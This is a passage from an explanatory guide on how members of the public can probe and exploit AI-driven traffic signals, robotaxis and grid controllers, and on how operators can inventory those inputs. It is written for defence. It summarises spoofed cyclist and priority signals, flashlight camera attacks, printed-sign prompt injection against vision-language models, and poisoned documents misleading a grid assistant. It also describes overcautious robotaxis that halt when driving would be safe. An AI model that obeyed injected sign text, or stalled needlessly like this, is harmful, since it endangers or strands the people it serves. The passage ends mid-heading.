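# How the public can find exploits in AI-controlled infrastructure such as traffic signals, and how to guard against it

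## How AI controllers run traffic signals, and why anyone can test them

At a traffic signal, vehicles and pedestrians whose paths cross take turns. A controller, usually a small computer in a roadside cabinet, sets who goes next and for how long. For most of the history of signals, the controller followed a timetable or a few rules written by an engineer. An AI controller uses a learned model or an automated optimiser instead, and by 2026 a few towns and cities let such software change live signals.

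An AI traffic signal controller takes its inputs from road users, and anyone on the road can see how it sets the lights. A person with no access to the signal cabinet or the code can therefore change an input, watch the lights and try again. Whether this reveals an exploit depends on the type of controller and how it gets its traffic data.

### Phases, timings and detectors

A phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a language model for signal control, uses a simple set of four phases for a crossroads: north–south through traffic, east–west through traffic, and a left-turn phase for each of the two roads. Controllers in the field often handle eight phases, with fixed rules about which ones may run at the same time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*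 (2026) models this eight-phase layout.

Engineers set time limits for each phase. The minimum green is the shortest time a phase can stay green, so that drivers have time to react and move off. The maximum green limits how long a phase can stay green while traffic waits elsewhere. Yellow warns drivers that the green has ended. Then every approach (each road leading into the intersection) has a red light for a short all-red period while the last vehicles clear the middle. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, a green lasts 15 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of red. Real values vary with vehicle speed and intersection width.

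Traffic loses most of those five seconds at every change of phase, so a controller that switches too often wastes capacity. Someone who can provoke needless switches, or hold a green on an empty road, can cause long queues without producing a dangerous signal.

Detectors measure the traffic. Wire loops in the road surface sense the metal of a vehicle above them, while cameras and radars cover a longer stretch of road. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering from bad sensor data, describes a typical modern system as turning these readings into estimates of queue lengths, vehicle movements and occupancy (how much of the time a vehicle covers the detector), then feeding the estimates to the controller. Controllers also receive button presses from pedestrians and, in some newer designs, radio reports from vehicles. When London moved to a new signal system, the migration covered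 almost 4,000 junctions, 1,500 pedestrian crossings and more than 16,000 detectors, according to UKAuthority. That is about three detectors per site, all on public streets.

### Four kinds of controller

Fixed-time control runs a preset timing plan with no traffic inputs, so it gives the same green time whether the road is full or empty.

Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors and simple rules. A typical rule holds the green for the minimum time, extends it by a few seconds whenever another vehicle crosses the detector, and ends it when a gap appears or the green reaches its maximum time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* describes this as the prevailing practice in the field. It also warns that many studies compare newer methods mainly with fixed-time plans, a weaker baseline than the actuated control most of these methods would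 replace.

An adaptive optimiser estimates the current state of traffic, calculates how different timings would perform, and adjusts the signals to suit. SCOOT and SCATS are long-established examples. Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* describes SCOOT as using sensors to detect traffic and adjusting the timings to manage queues and favour late buses. SCOOT has run in London for more than thirty years. An optimiser can be elaborate, but people wrote its method, which consists of a model of traffic, a quantity to minimise, and a search for timings that minimise it.

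A learned controller is different, because nobody writes its rule for choosing phases. Training produces the rule, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, built a representative one for a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds it receives sixteen numbers, namely the queue length and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each of eight lanes, and it picks one of eight phases. The simulator moves the traffic forward and then returns a score:

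reward = (fall in total waiting time ÷ 200 seconds) + (fall in total queue ÷ 40 vehicles)

If the total waiting time of the vehicles at the heads of the queues drops by 50 seconds and the queues shrink by 4 vehicles, the reward is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and if both grow by those amounts, it is −0.35. The training algorithm shifts the policy (the rule that maps the sixteen numbers to a phase) towards choices that scored better than expected. Training continues for 100,000 decisions, one every ten seconds, or about eleven and a half days of simulated traffic. The developers then stop updating the policy and use it.

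Two features of this procedure matter for security. First, the finished rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, so engineers cannot read through it to find inputs that trigger odd phases and have to test it instead. Second, the score counts only delay and queues, so a policy trained only on accurate traffic data is not rewarded for guarding against false data.

### What cities run in 2026

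The label "AI" doesn't reliably show which of these a city has bought. Nine signals on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, switched to adaptive control on 4 May 2026, according to *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) from Caltrans, the state's transportation department. The county's transportation agency, TAMC, notes on its project page, *State Route 68 Scenic Corridor*, that the project "has been described as" artificial intelligence, and the Salinas Valley Tribune treated adaptive and AI signal controls as the same thing. On these descriptions, the Highway 68 system belongs with the adaptive optimisers, which are older than the current use of the term "AI". A buyer would have to ask whether it also contains learned parts, as it may.

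Google's Green Light is AI in a stronger sense, but it does not control the signals. It models traffic at an intersection from Google Maps driving trends and proposes changes to the timing plan. City engineers review each proposal on a dashboard and use their own tools to make the changes they accept, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. In May 2025, Google (2025) counted 18 cities in the programme, with 114 intersections in Boston alone. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* describes the same division of labour, with the AI creating timing recommendations. Vancouver began a pilot under the same arrangement on 17 July 2026, to run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

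San Anselmo, a small town north of San Francisco, has used an AI-based controller since August 2025 to run the busiest intersection in Marin County in real time. The controller tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and selects the best timing from a set of allowable plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's summary, *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). This description suggests a fast optimiser that uses AI for perception, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. According to the summary, the system cut time spent at the junction by 30 percent, but a town official told Governing that the improvement data is imperfect and that the town is redoing the traffic study to get a fair comparison. The town has a grant to extend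 the technology to all twelve of its signals.

Beijing uses AI signals on a larger scale. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), whose headline announces AI signals at 19 junctions, describes a system in the Haidian district in which a large model analyses flow and queues and generates about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds. The lights then adjust automatically, for instance by adding 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. Average speeds at 13 of the junctions rose by about 21 percent after the change. The AI system controls live traffic, but the article doesn't say how it chooses among the plans or whether it was developed using reinforcement learning.

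Reinforcement learning has controlled real traffic signals in trials. The British company VivaCity used it on a corridor on the boundary of Manchester and Salford, and improved the system until it could run for long periods without constant human monitoring. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government programme, reports that the company's Greater Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years, with further trials in Cambridge and at one junction in Peterborough. In Cambridge the system managed vehicle congestion about as well as MOVA, the existing actuated system, and detected pedestrians and cyclists better. Matching a well-tuned MOVA is stronger evidence than beating a fixed plan, but it is still a modest result. An official at Transport for Greater Manchester told CiTTi Magazine that the product was still in development.

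The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and its partners spent 30 months fitting a learned controller to one real junction in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany, and finished in August 2022, according to the institute's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht*. In a Fraunhofer release, the team claimed to be the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning on real lights. That is debatable, because VivaCity was getting results from a junction in Salford in 2021. In a follow-up for a street in Bremerhaven, described in *Project KISLEK*, the institute planned to train and evaluate the controller in simulation, with a separate safety controller alongside it.

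*Traffic-R1* shows why headline claims need checking. According to the abstract, the model manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. These signals are at ten intersections in a Chinese city, according to the main text. In the appendix, Zou and colleagues explain that regulation and safety rules make direct, fully online control by the model infeasible. For routine traffic, a separate forecasting tool predicts the next day's flow from 30 days of history, the model drafts a timing plan, and human experts approve it. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision. In a six-week comparison, average queues were 9.3 percent shorter than under manual control, but this result is much more about decision support than autonomous control.

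Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulation. USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning cut total time spent in traffic by up to 19 percent in a model of Sheppard Avenue. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tests 18 methods of closing the gap between simulator and street under 33 kinds of mismatch, but the "real world" in its experiments is a second controlled environment. The live evidence for learned controllers is therefore limited to trials at a few small groups of junctions, while optimisers sold as AI are already in ordinary service. Anyone judging a particular product should first ask the vendor whether a trained model or an explicit search picks the phase, whether a human approves the change, and how often the software is updated.

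### What a probe is, and when the public can make one

A probe, usually called a "query" in machine-learning security, is one trial in which someone alters a public input and watches what the controller does. A public input is any signal the controller acts on that a member of the public can alter, such as a vehicle standing on a detector, a press of the crossing button or a radio report. One attacker that Li and colleagues consider can query the deployed policy without seeing its parameters, but can also read the controller's internal estimates of how good each choice is, which someone at the roadside cannot do. An exploit is a repeatable way, found by probing, to alter inputs so that the controller acts against its purpose.

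Public probing needs open inputs, visible outputs and a policy that stays the same between trials.

A signal that adapts to traffic has to respond to anyone who uses the road, so its inputs are open by design. An operator can make a given input harder to fake or give it less weight, but the only way to close the traffic inputs completely is to go back to a fixed-time plan.

The lights' visibility is even harder to remove, since drivers must see them to obey them. Saleh and colleagues base their attacker on this. It knows the traffic on one approach only, and the phase the controller chooses at each step. They state that they do not assume the whole phase can be worked out from one approach's lights. A driver in a queue would not see all of it, but a pedestrian on the corner, or a phone propped in a window, would see nearly all. The controller's data about traffic on the other roads stays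 hidden, and this is the main source of confusion for anyone running trials.

Stability is the easiest condition for an operator to change. The controller in the study by Saleh and colleagues is frozen, and it always takes its highest-rated phase instead of choosing at random among good ones, so identical inputs give identical outputs. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so a person may need many trials to separate the effect of a button press from the effect of a bus that happened to arrive. But what they learn remains valid as long as the policy does not change. A controller that kept learning on the street would be harder to test, but this would create a new problem because the probes would become part of its training data.

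The systems above differ in how well they meet these conditions. Fixed-time signals offer nothing to probe. With Green Light, traffic can affect the timing only through a city engineer, and Google sends the city its full impact analysis two weeks after a change, so anyone experimenting with the inputs would wait a long time for an unreliable answer. The routine plans of *Traffic-R1* are also a poor target, because one unusual hour is a small part of 30 days of data and an expert reviews the result. San Anselmo's controller reacts within moments and clearly meets the first two conditions. It probably also meets the third, as long as the vendor doesn't change the software.

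Old-fashioned actuated signals meet all three too, and drivers have always probed them, for example by rolling forward onto a loop to trigger a turn arrow. The engineer who set up an actuated signal knows what every such trick can achieve, but the designers of a learned controller may not, and a patient stranger could find behaviour that they never saw in the simulator.

### Probing and breaking in

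A probe uses an input the controller is supposed to accept, and the equipment works as designed. Intrusion means getting into the equipment itself to change its settings or issue commands. An attack can involve both. Saleh and colleagues point out that cryptographic protection of vehicle reports does not stop a person with compromised credentials from sending false ones. Stealing the credentials is intrusion, but sending the false report is probing, because it arrives through the intended channel and the controller reacts as it would to a report from an authorized sender.

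Intrusion is a real threat to signals, with or without AI. In 2014 Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in *Green Lights Forever* that they could enter a local road agency's wireless signal network and change the lights. They had the agency's permission, and they could get in because it had left the radio links unencrypted and the factory passwords in place. They could not make conflicting directions green together, because an independent interlock in the cabinet blocks that. Ten years later, TechSpot reported that the researcher Andrew Lemon had found an Intelight controller that was reachable from the internet and let him change its settings without logging in. His team located about 30 vulnerable units. He could not turn every light green either, but he could have set the timing to three minutes in one direction and three seconds in the other. The manufacturer's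 parent company, Q-Free, replied with a legal threat and said it had not produced the affected model for almost ten years, but conceded that some might still be in use. Standard computer security measures address such flaws, including passwords, encryption, updates and keeping the cabinet off the public internet. A city should apply all of them, but they won't prevent people from testing a signal by pressing the crossing button and watching how the light responds.

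## List every input the public can alter

An inventory of public inputs works best when it starts with the values the controller reads and moves outwards to the street. A list that starts with roadside equipment tends to miss inputs that arrive over the internet, and it hides that one action can change several values. For example, the simulated Cologne controller that Saleh and colleagues trained reads a queue length and a waiting time for each of eight lanes. If someone leaves a car stopped at the head of a lane, the queue grows by only one vehicle, but the waiting time rises every second and may eventually outweigh a real queue elsewhere.

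### How to make the inventory

1. Ask the vendor for every value the controller uses when it picks a phase or sets its length, including values from a cloud service or a neighbouring junction.
2. Trace each value back to an event outside the cabinet, such as a car crossing a loop or a phone sending its position.
3. Give a row of the inventory to each event that a member of the public can cause, imitate or prevent.
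4. Go to the junction with the signal engineer and cause each harmless event on purpose. Someone should stand on the corner and write down what a bystander can see.
5. Repeat the work after any change to the software, the detectors or the companies that supply data.

Each row records who can alter the input. This depends on what the controller checks, so the people who can alter it may differ a lot from the official list of permitted users. The row should also give the smallest number of people who have to act together, because some inputs hardly change unless many people do.

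The row also records whether people can only add false traffic to the input or can also hide real traffic from it. If they can only add traffic, an engineer can work out a worst case by assuming that the input is always on. The effect of hiding traffic is harder to bound, because real vehicles may sit undetected at a red light.

The next item to record is the equipment and credentials a person needs. A password or vehicle identity counts only if the controller rejects messages without it. The time until the effect shows also matters, because quick, visible feedback reduces the effort each trial takes. The list should also include any lamp or display that confirms the input registered, since without one a prober has to infer this from the traffic lights.

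The last entry is who bears the harm. A driver will probably stop using a trick that delays only himself, but may use it every morning if it saves him ten seconds and delays everyone else. An input that allows the second kind of trick therefore attracts ordinary selfish use as well as sabotage.

The inventory below covers an imagined four-way intersection with every common kind of input. Few real intersections have them all, and the times are rough estimates that the engineer should replace with measurements.

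| Input | Who can alter it | Add or subtract | Equipment or credential | When the effect shows | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a loop | Any driver | Add by stopping on it; subtract by stopping short | A vehicle | Within one cycle of the lights | Other approaches, or the queue behind the vehicle |
| Vehicle seen by camera | Any driver; anyone with a line of sight | Both | A vehicle, a strong light or an obstruction | Seconds to one cycle | Any approach in the camera's view |
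| Vehicle measured by radar | Any driver | Add by being there; subtract by staying behind a larger vehicle | A vehicle | Within one cycle | Other approaches, or the hidden vehicle |
| Approach speed | Any driver | Both, by driving faster or slower | A vehicle | Seconds | Others on the same approach |
| Push button | Any passer-by | Add | None | Within one cycle | Drivers waiting at an empty crossing |
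| Bus priority request | Bus drivers; outsiders who can imitate a bus | Add | A transmitter, and an identity if the junction checks it | Seconds | Cross traffic and other buses |
| Emergency priority request | Emergency crews; outsiders who can imitate them | Add | As for buses | Seconds | Cross traffic and real emergency vehicles |
| Phone app | Any user, perhaps from another city | Add; subtract by leaving the app off | A phone, and an account if the service checks it | Seconds to one cycle | Traffic that conflicts with the app's users |
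| Connected-vehicle message | Owners of equipped vehicles; holders of stolen credentials | Both | A vehicle radio and usually a credential | Within one cycle | Other approaches |
| Speeds collected from phones | A group, or one person with many phones | Both | Tens of phones | Minutes on a live map; weeks if engineers use it for new timings | Drivers on the affected streets |

The rows to test first are those for inputs that people can alter without a credential, that show an effect within one signal cycle, and whose misuse harms someone else. At this junction, these are the push button, the four inputs a driver can alter just by driving (loop, camera, radar and approach speed), and any app report, priority request or vehicle message that the junction accepts without checking who sent it.

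### Vehicles at loops, cameras and radar

Engineers don't need to guard against a driver who rolls forward onto a loop to get a turn arrow, because the loop is there to register vehicles. A driver who stops a car's length short of the loop on a quiet side road causes more trouble. The loop may not register the car, and the driver and everyone behind may wait through several cycles. Engineers can set an actuated signal to give the side road a green at intervals whether or not the loop registers anything. The buyer of a learned controller should ask whether it has an equivalent setting.

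Some signals respond to a vehicle's speed as well as its presence. Carscoops' *Two Cities Are Rewarding Slow Drivers With Green Lights* (2026) reports on signals that turn red for fast drivers. The designers want drivers to learn this rule and slow down. But a red light stops everyone on that approach, so one speeding driver can delay several careful ones. The inventory should record that effect even though the input works as intended.

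Cameras give the public more ways to interfere, because people can affect the image without driving a vehicle. A team from the United States and Germany studied cameras that combine several exposures to handle scenes with both bright and dark areas. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that rapid pulses from a strong commercial flashlight could make the combined image too dark, too bright or distorted. The tests included road cameras. The effect on the signal depends on what the detection software does with the spoiled image. If the software reports a fault, the signal can go to its fallback. If it reports an empty road, real vehicles lose their green and nobody gets an alarm. The vendor should be able to show which happens.

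The public can also alter a camera's input by placing a printed sign in its view. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments on vision-language models, which take in images and text together. The models treated misleading text on a sign as an instruction. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign on a crowded roof made a drone choose that roof 68.1 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 92 percent in a closed-loop simulation. Signs worked 81.8 percent of the time against the driving model DriveLM.

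The researchers needed many trials to get those rates, using a language model to refine the wording through repeated feedback and then adjusting colour, size and position. The models often ignored simple text signs. None of the trials involved a traffic signal, and a detector that only outlines and counts vehicles cannot follow text instructions. The published description of San Anselmo's system, for example, does not suggest that it reads signs. The camera row needs an entry for printed text only if the vendor's model can read, which a buyer can ask the vendor.

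The inventory includes radar mainly by analogy with cameras. A lorry can hide a small car from either sensor, even unintentionally, so this entry is easy to test with two vehicles and an observer.

### Push buttons

Anyone can press a crossing button for free, without having to cross. The button's maximum effect is easier to calculate than that of most inputs, because signals commonly store one request until they serve it, and pressing again in the meantime changes nothing. For example, if a junction has a 90-second cycle and a crossing stage that takes 20 seconds from the other traffic, someone who presses the button every cycle and never crosses takes at most 20 ÷ 90, or about 22 percent, of the junction's time.

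That calculation assumes a fixed rule for serving the button. A learned controller may treat the press as one input among many, and its training may have linked presses with other conditions, such as the end of a school day. A press could then add a crossing stage and also change which vehicle phase comes next. The 22 percent would no longer be a maximum, and the engineer would have to measure the worst case by pressing the button under many traffic conditions.

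Field reports of people exploiting buttons are hard to find, perhaps because people don't have to discover anything to press one. The closest documented case is an app that worked like a button people could hold down from anywhere.

### Priority requests from buses and emergency vehicles

A priority request can make a signal favour a particular vehicle, so it is usually the most powerful input at the junction. Many older systems for emergency vehicles use a flashing infrared light on the vehicle, according to Hackaday's *Spoofing an Emergency Traffic Preemption Signal* (2026). Vehicles often include an identity in the flashes to prevent misuse. A hobbyist reverse-engineered one of these systems to find out what it would take to control it. Whether the junction checks the identity is important for the inventory, because an unchecked identity gives no protection.

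In October 2024, NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* relayed an investigation by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Alwin Peppels, a security researcher, had examined the system that emergency vehicles and public transport use to request green lights. He found that an outsider could use it to change the lights at thousands of intersections from several kilometres away. The report does not give the number of trials he needed or the price of his equipment.

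Software updates could not solve the problem. According to NL Times, the road authorities have to replace equipment, and they expected this to take until at least 2030. A junction can therefore have a known weakness for six years, and its inventory should include the repair date and what limits the damage until then.

The case also shows why a list of permitted users is a poor guide to who can alter an input. Only emergency services and public transport were supposed to use this one, but anyone who could imitate their radio signal could use it too. The request may also bypass the AI controller, because in many installations the conventional signal equipment handles emergency requests and overrides whatever plan is running. The person making the inventory should find out where the request enters, since limits on the AI controller won't stop one that bypasses it.

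### Phone apps that announce a cyclist

The best-documented case of people with no more access than the public faking traffic at real signals comes from Dutch cycling apps. The apps reported approaching cyclists to traffic signals, which shortened the wait for green if they could. Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, of the security company Zolder, found a way to report nonexistent cyclists on two separate platforms. They presented the work in *Hacking Traffic Lights* at the hacker conference DEF CON on 6 August 2020.

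Zolder's researchers had no inside access. According to their account, *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, they came across videos of the project and wondered what a malicious person could do with it. They chose the cycling apps because anyone could download them. The first platform served a demonstration site where a special lamp lit up whenever the system recognised a cyclist with the app, so they could tell whether each trial had worked without having to interpret the traffic lights.

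The first platform checked that a cyclist was moving, so a false report of a stationary one did not work. When the researchers altered the app's reports to show movement, the lamp came on. The platform treated each new connection as a new cyclist, so they could create a continuous stream of false cyclists, and the signal cut the wait for green as far as its settings allowed. They also made the app report its user as a tram, but did not claim that any signal gave the false tram priority.

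The second platform, which covered signals in about ten municipalities, was easier to exploit because it required no proof of identity. A single false report was enough to make the cyclists' light turn green sooner if other traffic was present, or immediately if the junction was empty.

Zolder does not report the number of trials or the total cost. Its account describes false starts and some trial and error on the first platform. The researchers used free apps, a phone and ordinary computers, so the work mainly took skill and time. Once they had a working method, they could repeat it from any location at almost no cost.

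Neelen and van Duijn could turn the cars' lights red by calling a green for cyclists, but they could not call a green for cars. The signals' built-in safety system still prevented conflicting greens. They compared the effect to somebody constantly pushing the button at the light, and said it was annoying and could be indirectly dangerous if drivers lost patience.

The comparison with a button understates the scale, because a person can press only the buttons within reach, while someone using these platforms could have sent false cyclists to many junctions at once. The wider connected-signal programme was planned to cover about 1,200 crossroads, according to DutchNews' *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020). The phone-app row should record both what happens at one junction and how many junctions a single person can reach.

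The researchers reported the flaws to both developers but do not say what the developers changed. They note that the relevant message standard supports digital signatures, and that the systems they examined either did not use the protections in the standards or used them incorrectly. Signatures would have stopped an unregistered outsider but not a registered user who reports a false position. The researchers concede that the signals have to trust road users' input to some extent.

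### Messages from connected vehicles

A connected vehicle broadcasts its position and speed by radio, and some signal controllers use these messages to estimate queues. The evidence of manipulation of these messages comes from experiments. In Scientific American's *Could Connected Cars Pose a New Threat to Smart Cities?*, researchers describe their own experiments, in which a single car sending false data caused large traffic jams.

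People can also hide a vehicle from a system that relies on connected-vehicle messages by stopping its transmissions. The literature uses "ghost vehicle" both for false traffic and for hidden real vehicles. The Scientific American essay uses it for an attack that makes the controller infer a queue that doesn't exist. *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach* (Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues, 2021), when reviewing earlier work, uses it for a real vehicle that hides by disconnecting. A tender or test report that claims protection against ghost vehicles should state which kind it means.

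The same review lists four entry points for an attack on such a signal: the signal controller, the vehicle detectors, the roadside radio units and the units on board vehicles. This list is a useful check on the finished inventory, which should include detectors and onboard units because the public can influence both without entering any of the road agency's equipment. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine an attacker who first surveys the controller's type and settings, the layout and the lanes, and so does much of the inventory work from outside.

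### Speeds collected from phones

Map services estimate traffic from the movement of phones, which don't have to be in cars. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through the streets in a small cart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam.

Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). He noticed that the map showed heavy traffic around him, although there was hardly a car nearby. The crowd had unintentionally created the false reading with its phones, and he reasoned that he could reproduce it with phones alone.

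Weckert took more than a year to gather enough phones. He borrowed some from friends, together with their accounts and SIM cards, and rented others for the day. He then did all the work in a single day, without a rehearsal. Other people later repeated the effect, in one case with as few as 20 phones. Weckert chose 99 as a symbolic number, so 20 is a better estimate of the minimum to enter in the inventory.

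The false jam disappeared if the cart stopped, as Android Authority explained in an earlier article, or if a single vehicle passed at normal speed. The trick therefore worked only on an otherwise empty street, which limits its use for disrupting a busy road, although a false jam on an empty street can still send drivers elsewhere. The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page, *Google Maps Hacks*, describes this diversion of cars as the work's effect on the physical world but doesn't give the number of vehicles diverted.

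Google said that creative uses helped it improve its maps, but it did not describe a specific fix. As far as the published accounts show, the cart did not change any signal timing. Map data does reach signals through Google's Green Light, but an afternoon with a cart would probably have little effect on its proposals. A controller that used live map speeds to choose its next phase would be much more vulnerable.

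### No known field case against a learned signal controller

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of a member of the public exploiting a learned signal controller on a live street. The Dutch apps affected live signals, but the researchers describe controllers that shortened a wait within preset limits, and nothing in their account suggests those controllers were learned. The other cases above involve a map, experiments or priority equipment.

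This absence is weak evidence of safety. Few junctions have run a learned controller, so few people have had the chance to try. A queue caused by a false input looks much like any other queue, and a commuter who found a way to get an earlier green would have no reason to announce it. The people behind the known cases wanted attention: security researchers, an artist and, in the robotaxi cases, activists and a prankster. People who quietly exploited a system for private benefit would leave less of a record. This evidence doesn't show how often that happens, so it makes sense to test a learned controller for exploits before it goes into public use.

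### The same inventory for robotaxis

Robotaxis give the clearest field evidence of the public stopping an AI-controlled system. The public can alter two of their inputs, the scene around the vehicle and the demand for rides.

In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco activist group, found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. The group used abandoned cones to protest against the expansion of two services, Waymo and Cruise. Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night in July, when they stopped three cars in a little over an hour. On their best night that week they had stopped about ten.

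The published accounts don't give the number of attempts before the first success, but the method worked repeatedly after that. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* counted dozens of incidents over a few months, and members told Mission Local that they had sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once. The group also posted a demonstration on TikTok (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*), so anyone who watched it could use the method without having to discover it.

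The immediate remedy was for a person to remove the cone. In the activists' experience, company crews could arrive within ten minutes. Neither company told KQED why a cone had this effect. Waymo told Mission Local that the group misunderstood how the vehicles worked, called the practice vandalism and said it would notify the police. No technical fix appears in these accounts.

Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, gave KQED a likely explanation. He had found in open-source data, not from Waymo or Cruise, that ordinary objects can make driverless cars behave dangerously. Developers make the software very cautious because a safety violation would be serious, he said, so a car may fail to drive normally even when it is safe to do so. Stopping is a reasonable response when a car meets something unusual, but it also gives a member of the public a reliable way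 to block a street. This harms people with no part in the dispute. San Francisco's transport agency said that disabled driverless cars interfered with emergency response, public transport and everyone else's journeys.

People also try such tricks to deal with local nuisances. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put out a cone and a sign to keep Waymos off a dead-end street after complaints had apparently failed. An inventory based only on what hostile experts might do would leave out this resident, who had a grievance and many chances to watch the cars.

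The second public input is the booking. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on a long dead-end street in San Francisco. They all ordered Waymos at the same time and did not take the rides. According to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025), Waymo charged each of them $5, or $250 in total. Walz revealed the stunt in October 2025, and his account describes a single attempt.

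Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning, a local shutdown that Bedigan (2025) also reported. This contained the problem but denied service to people in the area who wanted a ride. Walz thought Waymo had handled it well and compared the event to the end of a big concert. The input is hard to protect because fifty real concertgoers would have sent the same orders, and the company could not have told the two groups apart until nobody got in.

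Participants in a San Francisco stunt ordered 50 Waymos through the app, as customers do, and paid the normal no-show penalty. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents this as an example of robotaxis' cybersecurity problem, which is right in the sense that it was a denial of service. But better protection for the cars' networks would have made no difference. The relevant controls are the limit on how many cars the dispatcher will send to one street and the fee for a no-show.

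### The same inventory for electricity

Electricity customers alter one input, demand, whenever they switch something on. The grid has to match their combined demand from moment to moment, so an AI controller that schedules generators, batteries or voltage equipment has to respond to it. The entries here are based on how electricity networks generally work, not on field cases of deliberate manipulation.

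| Input | Who can alter it | Add or subtract | Equipment or credential | When the effect shows | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household demand | Any customer, but usually only a crowd matters | Both | Ordinary appliances | Seconds on the network, though customers see little of it | Neighbours first, then the wider network |
| Home batteries, solar panels and car chargers | Owners, and companies that manage them remotely | Both | The device, or a login that controls many | Seconds to minutes | The same |
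| Offers to use less at busy times | Customers in a scheme that pays for reductions | Both, by raising use beforehand to exaggerate the later cut | Membership of the scheme | Hours, or the next bill | Other bill payers |
| Fault reports | Anyone who can contact the company | Add | A phone | Minutes to hours | Customers with real faults |

The number of people needed depends on the part of the network. If 50 households each switch on a 3-kilowatt appliance, they add 150 kilowatts of demand. On a regional grid carrying 10 gigawatts, that is 0.0015 percent of demand, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Moving that grid by 1 percent would take about 33,000 households acting together. But on a 400-kilowatt neighbourhood transformer, the same 50 households would use more than a third of the capacity. Walz's group needed only one street for the same reason. A grid operator should therefore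 make the inventory for each local controller as well as for the whole network.

Customers also find it harder than pedestrians to learn from what they do, because they can't watch the operator's equipment respond and the actions of thousands of other households obscure the effect of their own. A price that changes every few minutes would give them some feedback, as would a charger that slows down when the local network is busy. Operators will often want to keep these signals because they help customers use less at the right time. The signals still belong in the inventory, since a patient customer could use them to learn how the controller reacts.

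If one login at a company that manages home batteries or chargers can switch thousands of devices, a single person can do what would otherwise take a crowd. The grid controller would receive what looks like an ordinary change in demand.

Published work on AI in electricity grids has so far looked more at the information operators rely on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical transmission company that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and support operating decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and incident tickets. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action to an operator under time pressure.

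In that example the attacker gets in through a compromised supplier or document channel, which the public can't normally reach. Incident tickets may be open to anyone who can report a power cut, if the company turns customers' fault reports into tickets and the assistant reads that text. Thapa and colleagues do not consider this route. A company could close it by having staff write the tickets or by giving the assistant only the location and time of each report.

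## Work out what a trial costs the attacker

How soon a stranger would find an exploit among the inputs they can alter depends on how many trials the search takes and what each trial costs. Any estimate will be rough, because nobody knows in advance how common exploits are in a given controller, but an operator can still use it to tell which defences would slow an attacker down.

### Online queries and street trials

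Most research on probing concerns models that people reach over the internet, such as a filter that checks uploaded pictures. The company running the filter can charge for each query, limit each user's daily queries and close the accounts of users who misuse it. These controls matter because attacks can need many queries. An early method of fooling image classifiers using only the model's decisions needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*). Later methods needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

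Companies don't always use the controls they have. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews four documented cases involving deployed systems. In one, security researchers noticed that an email company's spam filter was adding its model's output to the headers of scanned messages. They sent it many emails and used the outputs to train an imitation model, which they could attack in private. In another, fraudsters in China used a modified phone to feed fabricated face images to a recognition app, and could try as often as they liked. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that a real attacker begins by finding a way to query the model without limit.

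On a street, anyone can do this from the start. A city can't charge pedestrians for pressing a button or limit how many times a car crosses a loop, and a passer-by has no account to close. But if inputs arrive through an app, a signal operator could in principle limit the reports from each account or charge for them, much as Waymo charges for no-shows.

### What a street trial still costs

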